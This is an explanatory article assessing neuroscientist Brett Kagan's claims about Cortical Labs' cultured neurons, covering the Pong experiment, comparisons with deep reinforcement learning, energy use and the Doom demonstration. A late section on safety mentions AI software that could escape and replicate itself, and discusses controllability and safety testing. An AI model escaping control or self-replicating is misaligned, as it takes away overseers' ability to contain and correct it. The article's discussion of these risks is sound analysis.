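# Brett Kagan's public views on biological intelligence and silicon AI

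## Kagan, Cortical Labs and how neurons in a dish are trained

Brett Kagan is a neuroscientist who leads research at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that grows living neurons on electrode chips and trains them on simple computer tasks. The company first drew wide attention in October 2022, when Kagan and his colleagues published an experiment in which human and mouse neurons learned to play a crude version of the arcade game Pong. In papers, talks and interviews, he has argued that neurons learn with less data and energy than artificial intelligence (AI) running on silicon chips, that they will work alongside silicon instead of replacing it, and that today's cultures are not conscious. Much of his argument is based on that experiment's set-up, in which a chip passes electrical signals to and from a layer of neurons, and a simulated world changes with the neurons' activity.

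Kagan studied psychology at Bond University and neuroscience at the University of Queensland, then completed a PhD at the University of Melbourne on cell therapy for the newborn brain, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Brett Kagan*. He went on to postdoctoral work in bioinformatics and regenerative medicine, according to Foresight Institute's *Brett J. Kagan*. The Org's *Brett Kagan* lists him as starting at Cortical Labs in September 2019.

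Sources disagree about Kagan's current title, but chief scientific officer has the best support. Cortical Labs' team page lists him in that role, with Hon Weng Chong, a medical doctor, as founder and chief executive. *Discussing Actual Intelligence with Dr Brett Kagan and Jenn Leung* (Widdicombe, Kagan and Leung, 2026), a March 2026 interview for Melbourne's National Communication Museum, lists Kagan as chief executive and chief science officer in its introduction, but as chief scientific and chief operations officer in its biography. On 31 October, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, called him co-founder and chief executive. But SNF Nostos' *Hon Weng Chong*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, names Chong as chief executive, and *Cortical Labs*, a page by the investor Blackbird, includes Kagan in the founding team but calls only Chong and Andy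 Kitchen founders. Nield's article is late enough that it could reflect a change of chief executive, though a title in a news story is weak evidence of one.

### Synthetic biological intelligence

Kagan calls what the company is trying to build synthetic biological intelligence, or SBI. In the March 2026 interview with Widdicombe and colleagues, he described AI as "software inspired by the brain" and SBI as "real brain cells working with computers". An artificial neural network learns when a program adjusts numbers in its code, usually over very large datasets, whereas in SBI living neurons learn by changing their connections in response to signals from the hardware. Kagan (2023) had already explained the choice to use real neurons in *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device*, a talk to a neurotechnology group. He pointed out that machine learning had borrowed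 much from the brain and asked, "why would you model what you can harness?"

The original definition was narrower. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), the Pong paper in the journal *Neuron*, used the term SBI for the way cultures organise their activity towards a goal when they receive sparse information about the consequences of their actions. A claim to have SBI in this sense requires evidence of learning, whereas anyone who wires neurons to a computer has SBI in the sense of the 2026 interview.

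### The DishBrain loop

The team called its Pong system DishBrain. Some of its neurons came from the cortex of mouse embryos. Others were human, grown from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary body cells that a lab has returned to a state where they can become many kinds of tissue. Kagan says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that a small sample of blood or skin can yield "an indefinite supply of neural cells". The researchers placed roughly 800,000 to a million cells on each chip and waited for them to connect and fire on their own, which took about ten days for the mouse cells and about eighty for the human ones.

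The chip is a multi-electrode array, a surface with about 26,000 tiny electrodes that can detect the neurons' electrical pulses, or spikes, and send pulses back. DishBrain recorded from 1,024 electrodes at a time and stimulated the neurons through eight.

The culture received all its information about the game through those eight electrodes. The choice of electrode signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulse rate rose steadily as the ball approached, from four pulses a second at the far wall to forty at the paddle's side.

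For output, the researchers marked off other areas of the chip as motor regions, some for "up" and some for "down". The software counted spikes every ten milliseconds and moved the paddle in the direction whose regions were more active. The cells land at random, and nothing in their biology ties one area of the chip to "up", so a culture has to change its firing to suit the layout if it is to play well. The software did no machine learning on the signal and only corrected for cultures that fired more in one region than in the other. In a pilot study, however, an algorithm tried several motor layouts, and for every later culture the team used the layout it had picked most often.

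The neurons were in a closed loop, meaning that their firing helped determine what stimulation they received next. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second, always in the same pattern. When it missed, random electrodes delivered pulses of twice that voltage at random moments for four seconds. After a pause of four more seconds, the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan calls a culture in such a loop "embodied". In 2023 he said explicitly that he meant only a statistical boundary between inside and outside, and was not suggesting consciousness.

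The whole result could have been a recording artifact. The recording also picks up stimulation pulses, and if the software mistakes one for a spike, the paddle may follow the ball without any input from neurons. Kagan and colleagues discovered during pilot work that their filter for these pulses was failing. They replaced it with one that ignores all motor readings whenever the system sends a stimulation command. They also ran the game on chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells, which would reveal any pulses the new filter missed.

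### Why random noise should teach anything

Animals learn from rewards partly through dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain. The team could not use that signal to train a flat layer of cortical cells, so they "had to go a level deeper", as Kagan put it in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. They turned to the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston of University College London, who also co-authored the Pong paper.

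According to the theory, any system that maintains itself apart from its surroundings acts to keep its sensory input predictable. The surprise of an input *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the system's internal model gives that input, so unlikely inputs have high surprise. A brain cannot compute surprise directly. Free energy is a related quantity that is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on surprise. A system can reduce free energy by revising its model to fit the input or by acting on the world to make the input fit the model.

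In Scientific American, Kagan illustrates this with a person reaching for an empty drink can. The person can live in a world where the can behaves as expected, but nobody could live in one where it turns into a chicken one moment and a firework the next. Pure noise is like the second can, because no revision of the culture's model will ever predict it. A culture that receives noise after every miss can reduce its surprise only by missing less often, so the theory predicts that its firing will drift towards patterns that return the ball. Kagan resists saying that the cells dislike noise, which he compares to asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

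The team tested the idea in the 2022 paper by measuring how unpredictable the neurons' firing was. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of electrodes and estimated the probability *p* of a spike in windows of a tenth of a second. The entropy of each cluster is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is zero when a spike is certain or never occurs and peaks at one bit when *p* is one half. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it jumped after the random feedback.

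Another result fits the theory less well. In some sessions the researchers replaced the noise with silence, and firing entropy after a miss then rose even higher than it did after noise. If cultures simply avoid whatever raises their entropy, they should have learned better with silence than with noise, but they learned worse. Kagan and colleagues called their evidence for the theory supportive but "not conclusive", and they described a more familiar possible mechanism: rapid, regular stimulation after a hit may strengthen the connections that were just active, while random pulses disrupt them. By March 2026 Kagan was telling Widdicombe and colleagues without qualification that the system learns because biological networks organise themselves to make their surroundings more predictable. The 2022 data do not settle that, and are much better evidence that this kind of feedback changes behaviour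 than that free energy is the reason.

### What the Pong study found

The main experiment covered 399 sessions of about twenty minutes. The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Change in rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | Longer (t = 10.44) |
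| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | Longer (t = 6.15) |
| Living neurons that received no stimulation | 42, from 20 cultures | No significant gain |
| A chip with fluid and no cells | 80, from 6 chips | No significant gain |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38, from 3 random seeds | No significant gain |

In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neurons beat all three controls. They also missed the opening serve less often than at the start and had more rallies of over three hits. More paddle movement cannot explain the gain, since the noise-driven paddle moved the most and scored no better than the other controls.

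The paper gives test statistics in its text but shows average rally lengths only in a plot. Dividing the t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a standardised effect of about 0.9 for the human cells and 0.6 for the mouse cells. The average human-cell session therefore improved by a little less than one standard deviation of the improvements across sessions. That is a respectable effect by the standards of behavioural science, but human cultures started out playing worse than the cell-free chips and the simulated noise, so part of their gain only brought them level with these controls. The 138 sessions also came from just 11 cultures and were not independent trials, so the very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The team did not randomise the experiments or blind the investigators to the conditions while they ran them.

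The cultures still did not play well. Kagan told his 2023 audience that the human cells, the best performers, ended up hitting the ball "a bit more than they were missing it", which implies an average rally of little over one hit. He added that 800,000 neurons is about as many as a bumblebee has, and that people would be impressed if a bumblebee did as well. The cultures also did not reliably retain what they learned, and seemed to start afresh at each session. The paper attributes this to the use of cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory.

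A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual signals. For a second group, a miss was followed by silence and a restart. A third group received no feedback. Stimulation still indicated the ball's position, but after a miss the ball bounced off the back wall and play went on. Only the first group improved over the session. The silent group still did better in the later minutes than the group without feedback, so interrupting play after a miss seems to have had some effect. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that consequences drive the learning and that stimulation alone does not. It cannot show which consequence caused the improvement, because the silent condition removed both the regular burst after a hit and the noise after a miss. The word "sentience" in the paper's title, used there to mean responsiveness to sensory input,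 was also disputed.

### From DishBrain to the CL1

DishBrain was a laboratory rig built around another company's chip. The CL1 puts the same kind of loop into a product. Cortical Labs launched it in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, according to Refractor. It holds about 800,000 human neurons and the equipment that feeds them and controls their environment. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives the price as $35,000, or $300 a week for remote access. Cortical Labs says on its product page that the device keeps neurons alive for up to six months and needs no outside computer. Customers program the stimulation and read the response, either on their own CL1 or through the online Cortical Cloud service. One outside programmer used the company's neurons, paired with a standard learning algorithm, to play the shooting game *Doom*.

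A buyer can send signals to the neurons but has to work out which signals to use. The choices DishBrain's designers made about electrodes, pulse rates and feedback still have no standard method. Nield reports that in a project with Honda Research Institute Europe, on steering a simulated agent around a grid, the Cortical Labs team tried almost 1,300 combinations of signals over more than 4,000 hours. Johnson Zhou, a software engineer at the company, told Nield that beyond growing neurons on silicon, the challenge is to find reliable ways to communicate with them and train them.

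Among silicon methods, Kagan most often compares his cultures to deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts a many-layered artificial neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. As with DishBrain, people decide in advance what counts as success. But the culture receives only pulses, without the score and the rule for improving it that a reinforcement learner is given.

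Kagan's comparisons are based on sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one player reaches one hit per miss after fifty rallies and another after five thousand, the first is a hundred times more sample efficient at that level, even if the second later plays flawlessly and the first never improves further.

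## Whether neurons learn from less data and energy than deep learning

Kagan has made both a strong claim and a more careful one about how little data neurons need. In 2023 he told New Atlas that the cultures were "still outperforming the best deep learning algorithms". *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, reports that cultures did better "when samples are limited to a real-world time course". Software can play far faster than real time, and the paper's claim removes that advantage by comparing players after the same number of rallies. It leaves open which would win with more practice.

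The experiments give some support to the careful version of the claim but none to the strong version, because the team never tested the most data-efficient algorithms.

### The Pong comparison

A 2022 workshop paper, *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first compared DishBrain's Pong results with those of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Habibollahi, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2023) published a more detailed version under the same title, with 40 separately trained copies of each algorithm. The 2025 paper used 150 copies and compared them with 174 sessions by human neurons and 110 by mouse neurons.

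The algorithms were DQN, A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). DQN estimates how much future reward each move will bring and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. A2C trains one network to choose moves and another to estimate how good the current position is. PPO does much the same but limits how far a single update can change the player's behaviour. All three are model-free, meaning they learn which moves lead to reward without learning to predict what will happen next in the game.

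The cultures averaged 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70. In the main comparison, the algorithms received the game as a 40-by-40-pixel image showing what had changed between the last two frames. The cultures received much coarser information through eight electrodes.

Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) list the averages in an earlier preprint of the comparison, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*. Human cultures went from 0.65 hits per rally in the first five minutes to 0.85 in the last fifteen, and mouse cultures from 0.72 to 0.85. In the last fifteen minutes, DQN and A2C averaged 0.74 and PPO 0.71. Since a rally ends with a miss, the human cultures returned about 46% of balls in that period and DQN about 42%. The cultures therefore missed slightly more often than they hit, a little worse than Kagan told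 his 2023 audience.

The lead in rally length over DQN and A2C is statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its significance is also overstated, because the reported statistics imply that the test treated roughly 2,300 measurements per group as independent, although the human data came from only 174 sessions. Human cultures missed 49.3% of opening serves, compared with 50.1% for DQN and 50.3% for A2C, and these differences are not statistically significant.

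In the preprint, human cultures improved by an average of 82%, against 22% to 30% for the algorithms. The 82% appears to be an average of each session's percentage gain, so sessions that started very badly count heavily. The human cultures' average rally length rose by 31%.

None of the algorithms significantly lengthened its rallies within 70 attempts, so the cultures were beating algorithms that had barely begun to learn. When the team ran the algorithms for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. There is no comparable long run for the neurons, which seemed to start afresh each session.

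### The curse of dimensionality

Critics objected that the image put the algorithms at a disadvantage. A program that reads 1,600 pixels has far more numbers to adjust than one that reads two, so it usually needs more examples, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Kagan replied in his 2023 talk that the team had tried simpler inputs and the algorithms "did even worse relative to the biology".

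The team tried two simpler inputs. The first replaced the image with four numbers giving the ball's two coordinates and the top and bottom of the paddle. The second gave only the ball's position, with its height sorted into eight bands to mimic the eight electrodes. The table shows average hits per rally in the first five minutes and the last fifteen.

| Algorithm | Image | Ball and paddle | Ball only |
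|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| A2C | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.71 |

Kagan's reply is right about DQN, but PPO hardly changed. A2C did better with the ball-only input than with the image, which contradicts the statement that simpler inputs made the algorithms worse. With the ball-only input, A2C also had significantly more long rallies than the human cultures in the last fifteen minutes (12.7% against 10.4%). Its share of long rallies had risen significantly from 9.8% in the first five minutes, which is some evidence of learning, although its average rally length barely changed.

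A more serious problem with the reply is that the simpler inputs left out information a player needs. According to the preprint, the four-number input gave the algorithm only the change in each number since the previous frame, which shows how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are. The ball-only input omitted the paddle, whereas the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle. The team also removed the networks' hidden layers, the intermediate steps that let a network combine its inputs in complicated ways. They later gave DQN two hidden layers and saw no overall gain, but the inputs were still incomplete. A better test would give the algorithm the same information that the electrodes gave the neurons.

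One program in the same study did keep up with the neurons. It was an agent based on active inference, the branch of Friston's theory that deals with action, and it had a model of the game with 2,368 possible states. With a memory of seven past steps, the agent matched the human cultures over the same number of rallies and sometimes beat them, but with a memory of three it did not. The team cautions that such agents depend heavily on their settings. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's closing description of sample-efficient, real-time learning as "unachievable by current silicon-based approaches alone".

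DQN, A2C and PPO are also poor examples of data-efficient learning. DQN dates from 2015 and PPO from 2017, and Khajehnejad and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that DQN is known for low sample efficiency. They acknowledge that, to save data, researchers often propose model-based methods, in which a program learns to predict the game and can then practise against its predictions. They left such methods to future work, partly because model-free algorithms often play better in the end and partly because some faster-learning methods need more computing power. Both are good reasons to prefer model-free algorithms for many jobs, but neither is relevant to which learner needs the least data.

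### A larger test on a grid

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues posted *Embodied Neurocomputation* in May 2026 and revised it in October. It reports the full results of the grid project, a larger study with better controls that Cortical Labs ran on CL1s with Honda Research Institute Europe. A simulated agent searches a six-by-six grid for food by smell. At each step the culture receives pulses at one of three rates. One rate indicates that the smell is strongest to the left, another straight ahead, and the third to the right or behind. If the range runs from 4 to 60 pulses a second, for example, the three rates are 4, 32 and 60.

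The software then counts spikes in three regions of the chip and compares each count with that region's resting level. The most active region determines whether the agent goes forward, turns left or turns right. The neurons receive regular bursts of stimulation after steps that earn a reward and random pulses after all other steps.

The team varied six features of the stimulation: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two timing settings. Four options for each pulse rate and three for each other feature gave 1,296 combinations. The team tested these on sixteen cultures in runs of 30 steps, then tested the best 64 on ten other cultures, which played either 150 steps without a break or five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests. Twelve combinations consistently beat the controls.

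The best cultures scored 1.18 times as high as DQN in the unbroken run and 1.25 times as high over five episodes, with the same number of steps. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as high as a replay of neurons' spontaneous activity.

The study provides good evidence that the cells adapted. All the signals entered through one central group of electrodes, and the three output regions lay at equal distances from it, so the right response had to come from the network in between. The encoding and decoding rules also stayed fixed during each trial. The researchers measured how often the chosen action matched the signal, which would happen a third of the time by chance. In the top 1% of configurations, matches rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth. A chip without cells stayed at about 10%. When the researchers reshuffled which region controlled which action in the recordings, the upward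 trend disappeared on average.

Between those two endpoints, matches fell to 33% in the second episode and only returned to 39% in the fourth, so almost the whole gain came in the last episode. In the top 10% of configurations, matches rose from 35% to 42%.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They searched only part of the range of settings, and they do not know whether the method will work with richer sensory input. The rest between trials was as short as the rest between episodes, so one trial may have affected the next. The feedback pulses had the same strength and width as the input signals, so it is hard to tell which of the two a good setting improved. The settings produced learning in new cultures, but how far they will transfer is unknown.

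### Best cultures against best algorithms

The scores of 1.18 and 1.25 come from comparing the top-scoring fraction of cultures with the same fraction of DQN configurations. The team put effort into DQN, trying about 9,500 configurations, but taking the top scores favours whichever side varies more. Suppose two kinds of player have scores that follow bell curves, both averaging 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10. The best 1% of the first kind will average about 0.43, and the best 1% of the second about 0.57.

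Researchers usually guard against lucky results by choosing settings on one set of runs and reporting scores from another. The team partly did this by testing its 64 shortlisted settings on new cultures. But it appears to have used that second stage both to make the final selection and to compare the cultures with DQN. Some of the cultures' lead may therefore be luck, and new runs of the twelve settings against the chosen DQN would show how much.

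The DQN in this study also had a handicap in sample efficiency. DQN normally stores past steps and learns from each of them many times, which helps it get more out of limited data. Zhou and colleagues let it learn from each step only once, to match the cultures. Reusing old data requires no new experience, so there is no reason to forbid it when testing which system needs the least experience.

The task is also so simple that a table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of its three signals and three actions, could hold everything a learner needs to remember. The team left out table-based methods on the grounds that such methods cannot capture the complex learning dynamics of biological and artificial networks. But sample efficiency is about how much data a learner needs, however simple the learner is, and a table-based method might need very little for this task.

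DQN caught up when given more episodes. Every configuration the team tested needed at least 20 episodes to equal the cultures' score after five. With up to 1,000 episodes, DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score. Zhou and colleagues point out that the cultures also seemed to be still improving when the experiment stopped, but nobody knows where they would have levelled off. It is fair to say that the cultures needed at most a quarter as many episodes as a DQN that may not reuse its data, and this is more informative than saying that they scored 1.25 times as high.

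The search undermines another advantage that Kagan and his co-authors had suggested. In the 2025 paper, they wrote that cultures on DishBrain arguably do not need the fine-tuning that reinforcement learning does. A year later, the team needed about 4,000 hours of play to find a dozen settings that worked reliably. Tuning DQN also took a lot of data, with 9,500 configurations at 150 steps each, or more than 1.4 million steps. The published comparison excludes both totals.

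### Fifteen linked devices

In October 2026, Thompson reported in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* that Cortical Labs had connected 15 CL1s in a system called HIVE. The linked devices divided tasks between them, and the company found better performance and more resilience in learning tasks. These preliminary company data are much weaker evidence than the grid study.

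Some improvement from linking cultures would not be surprising, even if no individual culture learned faster. If 15 independent players each choose correctly between two moves 60% of the time, a majority vote will be right about 79% of the time. HIVE may not work by voting, but researchers comparing 15 cultures with a single algorithm still need to rule out this kind of gain, for instance by also linking 15 copies of the algorithm.

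### Energy

Kagan's energy argument starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In his 2023 talk he said that biological creatures learn faster than machines and use less power. The Pong papers repeat the claim about power but contain no energy measurements. Whether his cultures use less energy than machines depends on whether one counts the energy used by the tissue, used by the device that keeps it alive, or needed to solve a task.

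The tissue uses almost no power. A human brain uses 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons, which is roughly 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. If cultured neurons use the same amount, the 800,000 in a CL1 need about 0.0002 watts. The estimate is rough because a flat layer of young cells may use energy at a different rate from a working brain, but it would have to be thousands of times too low for the tissue's power use to matter next to that of the rest of the machine.

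Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 readings of whole-device power from 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with 98% of readings between 10.6 and 25.5. A CL1 draws slightly more power than a human brain, with about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons. Nearly all of that power goes to the hardware that supports the cells and communicates with them. The device runs around the clock because the cells die without support, and it uses about 0.54 kilowatt-hours a day. Kagan's 20-watt figure for the brain leaves out the energy used by the heart, lungs and gut to keep the brain supplied.

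Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1's power use with the 579 to 641 watts of a typical workstation with a graphics processor. The workstation uses about 27 times as much power, but the two machines do very different amounts of work. They decline to compare operations per watt, because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic and nobody knows how to measure their capacity. Comparing energy per solved task avoids this problem, because it requires only the power and time each machine uses to reach the same result.

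The grid study contains enough information to estimate energy use. With the twelve best settings, each step took two or four seconds of signals, followed by feedback that lasted twice as long, so a step took 6 or 12 seconds and 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. The four two-minute rests bring the total to between 23 and 38 minutes. At 22.7 watts, the CL1 would use about 9 to 14 watt-hours in that time.

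A 600-watt workstation would use the same amount in roughly 50 to 90 seconds. The study's DQN, which had a single hidden layer of eight units, had to process at least 600 steps to match the cultures. An ordinary laptop should do that in seconds, and the team ran its much larger Pong networks on a quad-core Intel i5 processor, without a graphics workstation. Even if DQN needed several times the minimum number of episodes, it would use less energy than the CL1 on this task.

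The calculation leaves out the energy used to tune either side and the weeks of incubation before a culture can play. At the median power, 4,000 hours of searching would use about 91 kilowatt-hours. Future devices could be more efficient, because much of the power used by pumps, heating and electronics might stay the same if a chip held many more neurons. Linking existing devices does not bring that saving, since fifteen CL1s at the median would draw about 340 watts.

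## What he expects neurons to add to computing, and how he answers charges of hype

Kagan would use neurons for problems where conditions change and an approximate answer is good enough. In March 2026 he cited logistics and adaptive control as examples to Widdicombe and colleagues. He does not expect neurons to take over work that silicon already does well. After his July 2023 talk, a listener asked about preserving a trained culture's skill in software in case the cells died. Kagan answered that if a system has to learn something and then do it identically every time, "don't use biology".

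In 2023, Kagan said that blind people rely on guide dogs rather than guide robots because a dog can cope with a place it has never seen, whereas machine learning fails when its surroundings change. In 2026, he told Scientific American that a pocket calculator beats him at long division, but that the best reinforcement learning algorithm cannot match a person making tea in someone else's house. He was blunter in a May 2026 podcast, *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games*, saying that no physical AI system could make tea in someone else's house and that a robot in his own kitchen would shatter most of his cups. He also conceded that a purely biological system would probably never beat the best chess programs.

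Both examples compare silicon with a whole animal. A guide dog has hundreds of millions of neurons in its cortex alone, along with a body and long training. Kagan answers in an undated interview, StarTalk's *Synthetic Biological Intelligence with Brett Kagan*, that nobody knows whether silicon can reach general intelligence, but neurons already have, so the only question is how to get there. Animals do show that some arrangement of neurons can produce general intelligence, but not that engineers can build that arrangement on a chip, and Kagan himself says arrangement matters more than size. He notes that elephants do not navigate much better than bees, and that his team now gets better results from 200,000 cells than it did from 800,000.

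### How his remarks on AI have aged

In the 2023 talk Kagan described ChatGPT as amazing at what it does but limited to a very narrow range of tasks. He made a similar point in New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, saying that people instantly recognise an unfamiliar rubbish bin, which machine learning cannot necessarily do. Neither remark describes the AI of December 2026. General-purpose models now identify everyday objects in photographs, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

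The tea example has lasted better because it concerns robots, but part of what he said in May 2026 was already too strong. Robot vacuum cleaners have mapped unfamiliar homes for years, and in April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes. Making tea with a stranger's kettle and cups is harder. But the example only identifies a weakness in current robots, so it becomes a weaker reason to use neurons as robots improve.

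Kagan also named shooting games with hidden information as something computers find hard. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a detailed critique in an online newsletter, mentions as a counterexample OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game in which players see only part of the map. The program beat the world champions in 2019, after practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years by OpenAI's account. Silicon AI can therefore handle hidden information, but this example doesn't refute Kagan's claim that neurons need less practice.

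### Third-order complexity

Kagan also gives a physical reason to expect more from neurons than from transistors. He told Scientific American that a transistor has first-order complexity because it holds a single binary state, while a neuron has "at least third-order complexity" because it holds three or more interacting states at once.

A component's order is the number of quantities one must know now to predict what it will do next. For a switch, it is enough to know whether it is on. A neuron's response to the next pulse depends on the voltage across its membrane and on how many of its ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) are open or temporarily blocked. The standard model of the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, tracks four quantities: the voltage and three that describe the channels. Each channel quantity changes with the voltage,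 and together they change the voltage. "At least third-order" is therefore a fair description of a neuron.

Third-order complexity is an argument that neurons could be efficient, but it doesn't show that they can compute things transistors cannot. A laptop can solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, though it uses a great many transistors and steps to imitate one cell. The efficiency argument holds only if the equipment uses the neurons' extra states, and the CL1 experiments mostly reduce those states to a count of spikes.

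In the May podcast, Kagan used a similar set of levels but defined them differently. A first-order system reacts like a reflex once a signal passes a threshold. A second-order system transforms the signal, but in a way that does not build on itself. In a third-order system, past changes alter how the system will change in future. Some software, such as a program that learns to adjust its own learning rule, also fits the third description, so these definitions do not separate neurons from silicon.

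### What AI research could learn from cultures

In the 2023 interview with New Atlas, Kagan said two groups of AI researchers were interested in the cultures. One builds neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, and wants to reproduce in hardware what the cells do. The other wants learning algorithms closer to biology. He called this "more of a deep research question so far".

By March 2026 he was also describing a "third path" between brains and digital AI: hybrid machines that combine the adaptability of living cells with the reliability of electronics. He imagines a computer that sends each job to whichever part suits it, whether an ordinary processor, a graphics chip, a quantum unit or a biological one. He expects people to use neurons through the cloud at first, and later perhaps in robots, where he thinks low power use and fast learning would matter most. He does not expect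 neurons in laptops any time soon.

Kagan asks why anyone would model what they can harness. This is in some tension with learning from cultures, because if a chip could reproduce what a culture does, nobody would need to keep the culture alive. Kagan thinks such copying is possible but probably inefficient. He argued in 2023 that even one neuron takes huge computing power to model well, and that cultures have far more nodes and connections than any artificial network.

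The claim about connections is wrong. At 10,000 connections per neuron, a generous estimate for a flat culture, 800,000 neurons would have 8 billion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable weights. The point about modelling neurons is sound, but the listener had proposed something easier, which was to train a network on a culture's inputs and outputs. That would copy the culture's behaviour, not its cells. In the grid task, the culture chooses among three actions in response to three signals. The way a culture changes with feedback would be hard to copy, and an algorithm designer would most want to copy that.

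### Whether a learner in a dish is safer

Kagan told New Atlas that a self-learning system made of living tissue is "arguably a hell of a lot safer" than software that could escape and replicate itself. He repeated the argument on StarTalk, saying that even a superintelligence in a dish would be controllable and "just one brain".

He is right about copying, because a trained AI model is a file that anyone who gets hold of it can run elsewhere. A culture's skill is in its physical connections, which nobody knows how to download, and the cells die without life support. Cloud access doesn't change this, since the cells stay where they are while a remote customer sends pulses and receives spikes.

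But a learner can do harm without leaving the building if its output controls something outside. In the same New Atlas interview, Kagan described the company's planned cloud service as "like AWS, but for biology", a reference to Amazon's computing service. By May 2026 the service was running, and he said a partner hoped to install a thousand units in Singapore. Customers can connect the neurons' output to their own programs. The company has also linked 15 devices in a system called HIVE, so "just one brain" is a design choice and not a limit of the technology. Hybrid systems also include ordinary software, which people can copy.

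Today's cultures can barely play Pong, so none of this makes them dangerous. But if a system were much more capable, being unable to copy it would also make safety testing harder. Engineers can run the same test on a thousand copies of an AI model, or go back to an earlier version if training goes wrong. They can't do either with cultures, because each one grows differently and has no saved version to restore.

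### The Doom demonstration

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. More than 40 million people watched it, according to *The disembodied brain cells playing video games* (Barnes, 2026). Sean Cole, an independent programmer whom Kagan describes as a non-expert, built the system in about a week for a hackathon that the company held with Stanford University.

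The cells played badly, as Kagan says in the video. In Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, he compares them to a beginner "who's never seen a computer" and adds that "while they die a lot, they are learning". According to the magazine, they did better than a player firing at random.

Whether the cells were learning is much less clear than it was for Pong, because silicon handled more of the task. DishBrain converted the ball's position into pulses by a fixed rule. In the video, the company's chief technology officer, David Hogan, describes *Doom* similarly, saying that a demon on the left of the screen leads to stimulation on the left of the sensory area. But Cole describes a more complicated system in the project's documentation, *doom-neuron*. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Pong comparison, trains an "encoder" that reads the game and decides which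 electrodes to pulse, how often and how strongly. A "decoder" then turns the neurons' spikes into moves. The encoder can therefore learn which pulses make the cells produce a useful move, even if the cells learn nothing.

Cognitive Wonderland compares the cells to a bad game controller. The algorithm can stimulate the cells through eight channels, and the cells' activity selects among seven actions. The essay's author suspects that the algorithm would play better if it chose the actions directly, and found no sign that anyone had tried this. Scientific American, however, reported that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone, but gave no scores. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons, because Cole's documented tests removed the cells' signal without giving the algorithm direct control.

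In these tests, called ablations, Cole replaced the spikes with random values or zeros, and learning stopped. He concludes that the CL1 "is doing the learning", but the tests cannot show that, because both replacements would stop learning even if the cells were passing signals along in a fixed way. The decoder in the video only multiplies spike counts by weights and adds them up, so with no spikes every action gets a score of zero, whatever the decoder has learned, and random spikes carry no information about the game.

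Cole's better evidence is that rewards kept improving after he froze the encoder. That improvement may have come from the cells or from the decoder, which can still learn under the default settings. He also gives no figures. A stronger test would freeze both programs, or replace the cells with a simulation that responds to pulses but never learns.

The journalist Brian Buntz looked into the same question twice. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (2026), he concluded that the neurons' ability to direct play was unproven. He relied partly on Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts making the decisions itself. In Cole's documentation, that warning is about an optional, more complex decoder, not the one in the video.

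Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, then tested the software without any neurons. In the main set of runs, 27% of episodes passed his threshold with the signal intact, compared with 7% when he replaced it with noise and 8% when he silenced it. He took this as evidence that the decoder was not ignoring its input, but acknowledged that it could not show learning by living cells. The result also weakens Cole's case, because it shows that replacing or silencing the signal can lower performance even when there are no cells to learn.

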